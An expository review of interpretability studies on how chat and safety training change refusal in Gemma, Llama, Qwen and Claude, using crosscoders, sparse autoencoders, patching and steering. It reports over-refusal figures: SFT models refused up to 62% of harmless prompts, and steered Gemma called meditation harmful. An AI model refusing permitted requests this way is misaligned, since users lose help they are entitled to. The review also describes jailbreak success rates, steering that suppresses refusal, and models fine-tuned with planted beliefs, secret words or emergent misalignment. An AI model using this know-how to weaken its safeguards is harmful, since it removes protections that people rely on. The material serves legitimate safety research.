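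In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They found several latents that respond to different kinds of unacceptable request and are barely present in the base model. But the original crosscoder method had also marked thousands of latents as new, and about two thirds of those were largely present in the base model. Even with the corrected method, researchers can't tell whether training created a latent or changed when an existing one activates.

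### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so it has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent each concept with its own direction, and the slight overlap between directions causes few errors as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

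A model can represent three concepts with two numbers, for example by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is active, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. A later layer can therefore read each concept separately. But the first number changes whichever concept is active, so anyone who studied it alone would see it change with all three. Neurons in a feed-forward layer can respond to several concepts for the same reason.

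A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of latent activations, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up one vector for each active latent:

f = ReLU(e·h + b) for each latent

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Each latent has an encoder vector e, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the reconstruction. The constants b and c are also learned. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents' activations, so the SAE has to reconstruct each model activation from only a few latents.

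### One dictionary for two models

Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024. In the version that Minder and colleagues used, each latent reads the same layer of both models and has one activation but two decoder vectors:

f = ReLU(e_base·h_base + e_chat·h_chat + b)

h_base ≈ sum of f × d_base over all latents + c_base

h_chat ≈ sum of f × d_chat over all latents + c_chat

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its d_base should shrink towards zero. The relative norm difference measures this by comparing the lengths of the two vectors:

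Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A latent counts as base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. If a latent's vector has length 2 in the chat model and 1.8 in the base model, Δ is 0.55 and the latent is shared. If the base length is 0.1 instead, Δ is 0.975 and the latent is chat-only.

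Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of Gemma's 26, using web text and chat conversations. About 100 latents were active at a time. Their first crosscoder used the original L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's activation by the combined length of its decoder vectors, f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). They classed 3,176 of this crosscoder's latents as chat-only.

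### Two reasons why a shared latent can look new

The L1 penalty can shrink a latent's base vector to zero even when the base model contains the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In a simplified case, suppose a latent's true contribution is 10 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and the loss is half the squared error plus 2 for every unit contributed. The loss is lowest when each contribution is 2 less than its true value, or zero if the true value is below 2. The chat contribution therefore becomes 8 and the base contribution becomes 0. The latent looks chat-only, and the base model's true contribution ends up in the reconstruction error.

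The other artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two model-specific ones. If a shared latent has an activation of 3 and both its decoder vectors have length 1, its penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent with the same activation and decoder length have a penalty of 3 each, for the same total of 6, and they reconstruct both models' activations equally well. The crosscoder can therefore learn two model-specific latents for a concept both models share.

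Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one base-only and one chat-only, with nearly identical decoder vectors. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents activated mainly on different inputs. For those pairs, chat training may have changed when the model uses a concept without changing how it represents the concept.

### Testing the latents and changing the penalty

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. They take a latent's chat vector and find the multiplier β that makes it fit the base model's activations as well as possible:

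β_base = the β that minimises the sum of ‖β f d_chat − h_base‖² over many inputs

They calculate β_chat in the same way and divide β_base by it. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. For example, suppose a concept has strength 4 whenever it is present. If it is present in the chat model every time the latent activates, but in the base model only 75% of those times, then β_chat is 4, β_base is 3 and the ratio is 0.75. Repeating the test separately on the reconstruction and on its error shows which artefact is responsible, because decoupling leaves the concept in the base reconstruction and shrinkage leaves it in the error.

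They also trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, a different way of limiting the number of active latents that has no penalty on vector length. For a batch of 1,000 inputs and an average of 100 latents per input, it keeps the 100,000 strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. Without the length penalty, nothing pushes a useful base vector to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a shared concept into two latents, because the pair uses up two of the allowed activations instead of one.

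| Gemma 2 2B | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a scaling ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |

The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share of false chat-only latents was 50% with the L1 penalty and 13% with BatchTopK, and in Llama 3.2 1B, where it was 58% and 12%.

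The figure of 134 doesn't count everything that chat training added to the layer. When Minder and colleagues selected latents by their scaling ratios instead of by Δ, 301 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Gemma's chat training also combined several stages, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

### How much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain

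A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model writes. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat vectors of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own on 512 conversations.

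For nine tokens near the start of each response, adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap between using the base model's activation and using the chat model's. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, the half with the higher values closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with high Δ closed no more of the gap than those with lower values, which supports the view that many of the high-Δ latents were artefacts.

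Across whole responses, all the latents in the crosscoder's dictionary together closed 59% of the gap. The part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. So at least as much of the difference between the two models lay outside the dictionary as in it.

Much of the difference was also concentrated on the tokens of the chat template, where about 40% of the chat-only latents mainly activated. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on those tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the hybrid came at least as close to the chat model as one built with the most chat-specific half of the latents. This fits the finding that the refusal direction is easy to extract from the template tokens just before the response. It also complicates the comparison, because the base model had little or no training on the template. Some latents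 may therefore be chat-only because of the format and not because of what the user asked.

### Latents for different kinds of refusal

Other chat-only latents responded to false claims by the user, questions about Gemma's own experiences, or requests for a summary. Five were related to refusal. Minder and colleagues tested four of these on the same messages: a question about how to build a bomb, "Why are men so evil?", "Should sex hurt?", and a statement of dislike for French people.

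| What the latent responds to | Highest activation on test messages |
|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 76 on the bomb question, 0 on the other three |
| Stereotypes and hostility towards groups | 54 on the question about men, 48 on the statement about French people, 0 on the other two |
| Harmful content in the user's message | 77, 20 and 15 on three messages, 0 on the fourth |
| Sensitive content in general | 42 to 65 on all four |
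| A refusal that the model has already given | 45 after a refusal to insult Swiss people, 29 after a refusal to say where Paris is |

The last latent tracks refusals whether or not the request was harmful. The other four capture distinctions within harm that a single harmful-versus-harmless direction would not show. By the scaling test, these four were also weakly present in the base model, with ratios of 0.15 to 0.25 on the reconstruction. This could reflect an early form of the same concept or an overlap with related ones.

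Minder and colleagues tested two of the latents by steering, adding each latent's chat vector to Gemma's activations while it read "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions latent, Gemma replied that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. The stereotype latent had to be steered five times as strongly, relative to its highest normal activation, to produce a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, Gemma still went on to talk about cheese.

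The different excuses show that each latent carries its own content beyond a general signal to refuse. But the published example is a single harmless question, so it doesn't show whether Gemma's ordinary refusals depend on these latents.

The crosscoder also can't show whether training created these latents because, according to Minder and colleagues, it can't distinguish a new latent from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted. Base models already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones along some directions, so chat training may have built the refusal latents from existing information.

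### A general harmful-request feature in Claude

Anthropic researchers proposed an account of this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They drew attribution graphs, which trace how features in earlier layers contribute to later features and to the output. In these graphs, features for particular harms contribute to a general feature for harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the model learned the specific features in pretraining and that fine-tuning combined them into the general one.

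The evidence that chat training built the general feature from specific ones is indirect, because an attribution graph describes only the finished model. The graph can show that the general feature draws on the specific ones, but the base model might already combine them in the same way. Training a crosscoder on the base and final versions of Claude would be a more direct test. Only Anthropic could run it, because the weights are not public.

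An attribution graph also describes a substitute for the model. Barez and colleagues explain that the method replaces the feed-forward layers with learned features, copies the attention patterns from the original run, and adds a correction for whatever the features miss. The copied patterns and the correction make the substitute match the original exactly on the prompt being studied. When the substitute for an 18-layer test model used the features alone, its most likely next token matched the original's for only about half of the prompts. Copying the attention patterns is especially limiting for studying refusal, because the graph can't show why a head attended to a harmful word.

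### What preference training rewards

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied which features preference training uses when it can change only features. They froze the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2 and trained a small adapter that raises or lowers SAE features at one layer. They trained the adapter on general preference pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen reference model.

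A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concerned ideas such as ethics, safety and honesty, and "style" features concerned formatting and punctuation. The adapter reduced the alignment features' share of active features by 44% in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one, and increased the style features' share by 155% and 256%.

To see which changes mattered, the researchers cancelled the adapter's effect on one category at a time and measured the preference loss, where lower is better.

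| Model | Full adapter | No changes to alignment features | No changes to style features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

Most of what the adapter learned in the 2B model thus depended on style. Retraining the adapter without access to style features raised the 2B model's score on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1, but raised the larger model's score only from 62.1 to 62.8.

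This is evidence about what the objective rewards, not a comparison of a model before and after ordinary training. The models had already gone through alignment training, and the adapter damaged them badly, with the 9B model's win rate on a test of open-ended answers falling from 34.7% to 0.2%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO has no KL penalty. Their data also weren't about harmful requests. Still, an objective that compares whole responses can reward any regular difference between them, so style may explain part of what DPO changed in Llama-2's safety neurons.

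### Political features before and after training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared features in the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would". The base model often continued them as a partisan would, while the Instruct model listed several points of view. Although the study concerns partisanship rather than harmful content, it raises the same question of whether training removes a tendency or stops the model from acting on it.

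Tam trained an SAE on layer 18 activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, and identified five recognisably political features, such as attacks on Joe Biden. On a set of 84 prompts, these features activated occasionally in the base model but never in the Instruct model. The prompts activated 706 different features in the base model and 244 in the Instruct model, and on an average prompt only 18 of the 64 active features were the same in both.

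Tam then added the vectors of individual features during generation. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when the anti-Biden feature was added, and a moral imperative when a feature for progressive advocacy was added. The Instruct model gave a balanced description both times. Tam concludes that training left the political structure in place but cut its causal path to the output.

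"Cut" is probably too strong a word. In earlier work, Tam changed the Instruct model's political answers by pushing along a whole partisan direction, so some path to those answers must remain. In the new experiments, pushing along that direction moved the model's partisan score about eight times as far as the anti-Biden feature did at the same setting. The push from a single feature may have been too weak to change the Instruct model's usual answers.

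The five features' inactivity in the Instruct model is also less striking because they were rarely active in the base model either. There, the anti-Biden feature responded to a prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the social justice feature responded to six prompts, including ones about breakfast and buying a car. Tam also measured partisan scores in both models along a direction learned only from the Instruct model, and notes that the base model's scores may not reflect partisanship. A probe trained on the base model would help, as would a dictionary trained on both models together.

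### Backup features for refusal

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to study refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the features that refusal depended on were normally inactive when the model read a harmful request. They became active only when the researchers suppressed other features, and then helped to keep the refusal in place. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect.

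The result resembles the backup neurons that Li and colleagues found in vision-language models. It also shows that comparisons between a base and a chat model can miss backup features. A crosscoder learns from ordinary runs, which don't show a backup feature's role in refusal, so training could have added safeguards that no list of chat-only latents would reveal.

Many of the refusal features were hard to interpret. Their automatically generated descriptions often mentioned programming or punctuation, although some mentioned harm. Prakash and colleagues asked three people which kinds of harm each feature concerned, given its description and the text that activated it most. Their answers matched the kinds of harmful request that activated the feature only 13% of the time. But when the researchers amplified the backup features in Gemma and asked about the benefits of meditation, the model called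 meditation potentially harmful. When they amplified the features more, it refused to answer.

### Crosscoders for small changes and unrelated models

Crosscoders have more trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model in one limited respect. When Minder and colleagues applied the BatchTopK crosscoder to a medical version of Gemma and to a reasoning model given further reinforcement learning, it found no latents specific to the later model. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training objective. They argue that representing a change that affects few tokens hardly reduces the average reconstruction error, so shared latents take up nearly all of the budget.

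Their variant reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that are not shared, and requires those latents to predict the difference between the two models:

delta loss = ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − sum of f × (d_tuned − d_base)‖²

The sum leaves out the shared latents, so they can't account for the difference. Part of the training text is responses written by each model, and both models process all of them, so the effects of fine-tuning appear more often in the data.

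Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters with known changes, such as false beliefs or a secret word. Some of the models showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to bad behaviour in general. In one of these models, a latent responded to words such as "sorry", "cannot", "ethical" and "consent". Across the ten models, steering confirmed that the method had found latents that influence the trained behaviour. The method outperformed other SAE-based methods but only matched methods that use no feature dictionary.

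Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the comparison to models from different developers. Their crosscoder divides its latents in advance into a shared set and one exclusive set for each model, and fixes an exclusive latent's decoder vector for the other model at zero. In a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, steering one of the latents exclusive to GPT-OSS-20B could switch its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text on or off. In a comparison of Qwen3-8B with Llama, a latent exclusive to Qwen3-8B controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party.

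The design forces some latents to be exclusive to one model, so a latent's exclusivity is weak evidence that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested their method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. It recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many. It is a worse tradeoff for learning what alignment training does. Differences between two unrelated models can also come from their pretraining data and architecture.

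### How far to trust a feature dictionary

The most basic doubt is whether the latents are the model's own units. An SAE succeeds if it reconstructs activations from a few latents, and many different dictionaries can do that about equally well. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent and clear features are the most stable, while rare ones vary a lot. Latents for harmful requests could easily be rare in a dictionary trained mostly on ordinary text.

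The division between latents also depends on the SAE used. A feature in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, so Gemma's separate latents for harmful instructions and for stereotypes might merge or divide further in an SAE of another size. A narrow feature can also absorb part of a general one. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words beginning with S fails to activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. Similarly, a general latent for harm could fail to activate on a question about bombs because a latent for bombs had absorbed that case. A zero in the table of refusal latents therefore doesn't prove that the model does not represent that kind of harm.

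Some dictionaries contain duplicate features, and in a poorly tuned SAE, 10% to 50% of features may almost never activate. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable for questions about one known concept, since dictionaries are better suited to exploring. The five refusal latents in Gemma come from one crosscoder at one layer. They would be stronger evidence about chat training if they reappeared in crosscoders trained with other seeds and dictionary sizes, and if switching them off changed how Gemma responds to the requests that activate them.

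## Three training objectives applied to the same models

Several stages of training usually separate a base model from its chat version, so comparing the two can't show which stage caused a change. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same three base models with each of three objectives. They found that which components most influence refusal depends on both the objective and the model family.

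The differences between the trained models are fairly clear, but their cause is less clear because one of the objectives used different training data. Nguyen and colleagues' data support only part of their claim that no objective gives a model distributed refusal, preserved capability and easy correction all at once.

### Nine models from three base models

Nguyen and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained every weight. For SFT, they used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. For reasoning SFT, they preceded each answer with an explanation of why the request was safe or harmful. The data came from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* by Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), who had generated the explanations with GPT-4o.

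The other objective was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which requires a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. The SFT data had no rejected responses, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the 4,000 safety prompts with the original BeaverTails dataset, which gave 11,179 training examples. ORPO therefore used almost three times as many safety examples as the other methods, and apparently none of the ordinary instructions.

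SFT and reasoning SFT used the same prompts, but ORPO did not, although the paper says that it held the training data fixed. Any difference between ORPO and the others could come from the objective, the extra safety data or the missing instructions. Running SFT on only the preferred responses from ORPO's dataset would help separate these explanations.

### How ORPO penalises the rejected response

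Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed ORPO after noticing that SFT on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF also made a small model more likely to produce the rejected ones. SFT makes a whole style of text more likely, and the two responses to a prompt often share that style. Therefore, even though SFT lowers the logits of competing tokens at each step, it does not always make a harmful answer less likely overall.

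ORPO adds a penalty to the SFT loss. Let P(y) be the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of response y. The odds of the response and the full loss are

odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

loss = −log P(y⁺) − λ log σ(log [odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)])

Suppose P is 0.4 for a refusal and 0.5 for a harmful answer. Their odds are 0.67 and 1, the ratio is 0.67, and the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.92. If training moves the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.2, the odds become 1 and 0.25, the ratio rises to 4, and the penalty falls to 0.22.

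The gradient shows how hard the loss pushes on each response. For the rejected response, the weight is

λ × 1 / (1 + odds ratio) × 1 / (1 − P(y⁻))

With λ = 0.1, the value Nguyen and colleagues used, the weight pushing the harmful answer down is 0.12 at the start of the example and 0.025 at the end. The weight pushing the refusal up is 1.10 at the start, mostly from the SFT term. ORPO is thus largely SFT with a mild penalty on the harmful answer, which is strongest when the model is likely to give that answer.

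Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't compare the model with a frozen copy of itself, so it has no explicit or implicit KL penalty. When Hong and colleagues trained the same small model with ORPO and λ = 1, the rejected responses became less likely, while the preferred ones became more likely by about as much as they had under SFT.

### More refusals and fewer harmful answers

Nguyen and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, 60 in each of seven formats that included direct requests, role play and simple ciphers. To measure over-refusal, they used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble dangerous ones.

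| Model | Attack success on StrongREJECT | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama, SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama, reasoning SFT | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama, ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, base | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma, SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
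| Gemma, ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, base | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen, SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen, reasoning SFT | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

SFT produced the most refusals of harmless prompts in every model family, yet it was also the least safe objective on StrongREJECT. After SFT, Llama refused much more often but was not much better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. It refused well over half of the harmless prompts and still answered a third of the harmful ones.

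Reasoning SFT helped a lot on StrongREJECT but hardly at all on WildJailbreak in Llama and Qwen. ORPO did best on both, though its additional safety data may explain part of this.

### Estimating effects before measuring them

To find the components responsible for refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching, which needs a separate run of the model for every component. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one on 256 pairs of prompts would take more than 260,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If M is the score of interest, a is a component's activation on one prompt and a′ its activation on the other, then

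exact effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimate = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, however many components the model has (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*). For 256 pairs, that is 768 passes.

The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear. If the score is M(a) = 4a − a² and the activation changes from 0 to 5, the slope at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 4 × 5 = +20. The exact effect is 20 − 25 = −5, so the estimate has the wrong sign and four times the correct magnitude.

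Errors in real models can also be large. Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects in a small model (R² = 0.27), and recommended using the estimate to narrow the search before applying a more exact method. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for the five components with the largest true effects. As a share of the range of true effects, the error was 20% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the task, and 61% in Gemma-2-9B on a test of factual recall. Neither study tested refusal.

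Averaging over many prompts doesn't necessarily help, because each component's error tends to be similar from prompt to prompt, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*.

To narrow the search, Nguyen and colleagues first swapped the whole residual stream between harmful and harmless prompts at each layer and kept the five layers with the largest effects. Within these layers, they used attribution patching to choose five attention heads, then measured the exact effects of those heads and of the feed-forward layers.

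The exact measurements correct any errors for the components that reached this stage, but they can't recover a head that the estimate ranked too low. Zhang and Wang describe a GPT-2 head with the seventh-largest true effect that attribution patching ranked 27th. *AtP* (2024) shows that this can happen when a component's direct effect on the output cancels against its effects through later layers as the gradient adds them up.

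### Reading the signs

The reported effects measure what happens when a component's activation on a harmful prompt is replaced with its activation on a harmless one. Let L be the logit of the most likely refusal token minus that of the most likely compliance token. The effect is

effect = (L patched − L harmful) / (L harmless − L harmful)

Suppose L is 4 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one. If patching a component lowers L from 4 to 1, its effect is (1 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = +0.5. The patch moves L halfway to its value on the harmless prompt, so the component was promoting refusal. If patching raises L to 6, the effect is (6 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = −0.33. The patch makes the model more inclined to refuse, so the component was suppressing refusal.

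### Where the largest effects appear

| Model | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Head 25 in layer 30: −0.33 | Feed-forward layer 31: +0.90 | Spread over several feed-forward layers |
| Gemma | All tested components: +0.24 to +0.47 | Feed-forward layers 39 and 37: −0.44 and +0.25 | All tested components: +0.24 to +0.47 |
| Qwen | Late feed-forward layers support refusal | Feed-forward layer 31: −0.36 | Feed-forward layer 32: +0.48 |

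In Llama, one attention head dominates after SFT, while feed-forward layers dominate after reasoning SFT and ORPO. The head works against refusal, and its effect shrinks from −0.33 after SFT to −0.20 after reasoning SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may explain why attack success falls in the same order.

The head could be doing exactly the same thing in all three models, even though its measured effect differs. The effect is the change in L divided by the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, and better safety training probably widens that gap. If the head always changed L by 2, its effect would be −0.33 with a gap of 6 and −0.15 with a gap of 13. Publishing the changes in L before dividing by the gap would settle this.

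The paper also argues that reasoning SFT produces its own type of refusal circuit in every family. The refusal directions partly support this. In all three families, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning SFT direction. The components give less support. Feed-forward layers had the largest effects in every family, but the strongest layer supported refusal in Llama and opposed it in Gemma and Qwen.

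Part of this difference may come from the models' output format. After reasoning SFT, Gemma and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before answering, while Llama often refused direct requests immediately. A refusal token is therefore a more natural next token at the end of the prompt for Llama than for Gemma or Qwen, so the same score may measure different things in different models.

Nguyen and colleagues checked the rankings by resampling the prompts 1,000 times. Llama's head 25 stayed among the top five components in 98% of the samples, so its prominence after SFT doesn't depend on a few unusual prompts. The rankings for Gemma after SFT and ORPO were much less stable, as expected if many components have similar effects. Resampling prompts doesn't account for variation between training runs, which could also change which components matter.

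### The conflict with accounts centred on attention heads

These results seem to conflict with work that attributes refusal mainly to attention heads, such as Zhou's head-scoring experiments and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). This is clearest in Qwen, where the strongest head after ORPO had an effect of +0.19, compared with +0.48 for a feed-forward layer.

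Replacing the activation of Llama's head 25 with its harmless version makes the model more inclined to refuse. In the earlier work, disabling important heads made models answer harmful requests. The head 25 result is therefore closer to the opposite of what the attention-centred account describes, although Nguyen and colleagues consider it consistent with that account.

The search also favoured late components. Swapping the residual stream replaces everything earlier layers wrote to it, so a swap near the end of the network carries over the other prompt's almost finished response. Late layers would score highest on this test under almost any mechanism. The component tests therefore did not cover heads that pick out harmful words in the early or middle layers.

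Both sets of findings can be right if earlier heads collect information about harm and later feed-forward layers turn it into refusal. Weng and colleagues found this pattern when they compared base and instruction-tuned models. The comparison of effect sizes is also uneven, because one is for a single head and the other is for a whole feed-forward layer.

### Testing the three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues describe an "alignment trilemma", arguing that none of the three training objectives meets all three of their goals. They want refusal to be distributed over many components, so that no single failure disables it. They also want to make the model safer without reducing its capability, and to let developers correct its safety behaviour with small, local edits.

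Spreading refusal across many components conflicts, almost by definition, with being able to correct it by changing a single one. If 50 components each contribute 2% of a refusal, changing one can't make much difference. No experiment is needed to show this, and the conflict doesn't involve capability.

Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction at five layers, then measured attack success on 250 WildJailbreak prompts and tested capability with 200 MMLU questions, scored by accuracy. They compared steering at the layers where the direction was largest relative to the activations with steering at the layers where patching had the largest effects. The table shows results without steering and with the strongest steering.

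| Model | Steered layers | Attack success | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | Largest direction | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, reasoning SFT | Largest direction | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | Largest direction | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | Largest patching effect | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Largest direction | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
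| Qwen, ORPO | Largest patching effect | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

Steering made Gemma safer without visibly lowering its MMLU accuracy. In Qwen, the loss of accuracy depended on which layers were steered. Llama's accuracy collapsed under steering after every training objective. After SFT, it fell from 35.5% to 0% at half the maximum steering strength used in the other models. Guessing would score about 25%, so Llama had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost specific knowledge. Whether steering preserves capability therefore seems to depend more on the model and the layers than on the training objective.

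The measurements are also noisy. Before any steering, the Qwen ORPO model scored 49.5% in one experiment and 57.0% in the other. Nguyen and colleagues ran each evaluation once and note that their steering code can change the baseline.

The tests of small edits are the weakest part of the argument. Nguyen and colleagues steered individual attention heads in Llama and Gemma, but not individual feed-forward layers, which had the largest effects in most of the models. In Llama, the output broke down even at a steering strength of zero, which should have changed nothing. This suggests a problem with the intervention, so the test provides little evidence about whether Llama's refusals can be corrected.

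Gemma after ORPO comes close to meeting all three conditions. Its refusal is distributed, and steering it away from refusal at several layers reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 31.6% to 20.4%. Attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%, and MMLU accuracy stayed at 45.0%. The model falls short mainly because steering a single head didn't help. Nguyen and colleagues also count its over-refusal as a failure to separate safety from capability, which is a different standard from keeping MMLU accuracy stable under steering.

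Nguyen and colleagues report no MMLU scores for the base models, so their data can't show whether the training itself reduces capability. Hu and colleagues do report them for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by Hu and colleagues | Average attack success | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 38.7% |
| SFT with safety data | 9.2% | 60.5% |
| Reasoning SFT with safety data | 5.4% | 58.9% |
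| DPO | 1.0% | 58.0% |
| DPO with separate weights for reasoning and answer | 0.8% | 58.3% |

Here safety improved greatly while accuracy fell at most 2.5 points below that of SFT, and every trained model did much better than the base model. The last row also covers preference training on responses with reasoning, which Nguyen and colleagues left for future work. These results make a general trade-off between safety and capability less plausible, although they come from different tests and don't show how refusal works inside the models.

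The trilemma is therefore best read as a description of the nine models tested. Nguyen and colleagues tested one model size per family, either 8 or 9 billion parameters. They left out online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own new responses, because they could not have matched the training data. Developers widely use such methods, which could produce different circuits.

### A study that points to the middle layers

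Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, reached a different conclusion about where training has its effect. Chaudhury compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each layer, Chaudhury inserted the Instruct model's activations into the base model and measured the change in

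log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)

The preference for y⁺ increased most around layer 8, in the middle of the network, while early and late layers had little effect. Inserting the base model's activations into the Instruct model changed little at any layer.

This pattern is hard to interpret. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream, patching the last layer should make the base model's preferences almost identical to the Instruct model's. A small effect there would mean that the two models hardly differed on these pairs. The larger effect at layer 8 would then come from combining the first half of one model with the second half of the other, not simply from transferring what the Instruct model learned in training.

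The supporting analyses don't resolve this. Chaudhury fitted a regression that sets unhelpful coefficients to zero, and only the coefficient for layer 8 stayed non-zero. But it was −0.18, so a larger difference between the models at that layer predicted a smaller gain. In another test, four components of the activations reproduced the full effect. In the text, Chaudhury reports that these components hold about 15% of the variance, but the figure in the accompanying table is 98.6%. If the table is right, the result is unsurprising, because the four components contain nearly all the variation in the original activations.

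It is also unclear which training the study measured. Chaudhury describes the Instruct model as supervised fine-tuned in one place and labels it DPO in another.

Even without these problems, the two studies could reach different conclusions about location because they measured different effects. Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts within one trained model to find where the difference between the prompts affects the first words of a response. Chaudhury swapped activations between two models given the same text, which shows where a change made by training can affect the likelihood of a whole response. Many of Chaudhury's pairs were also unrelated to refusal.

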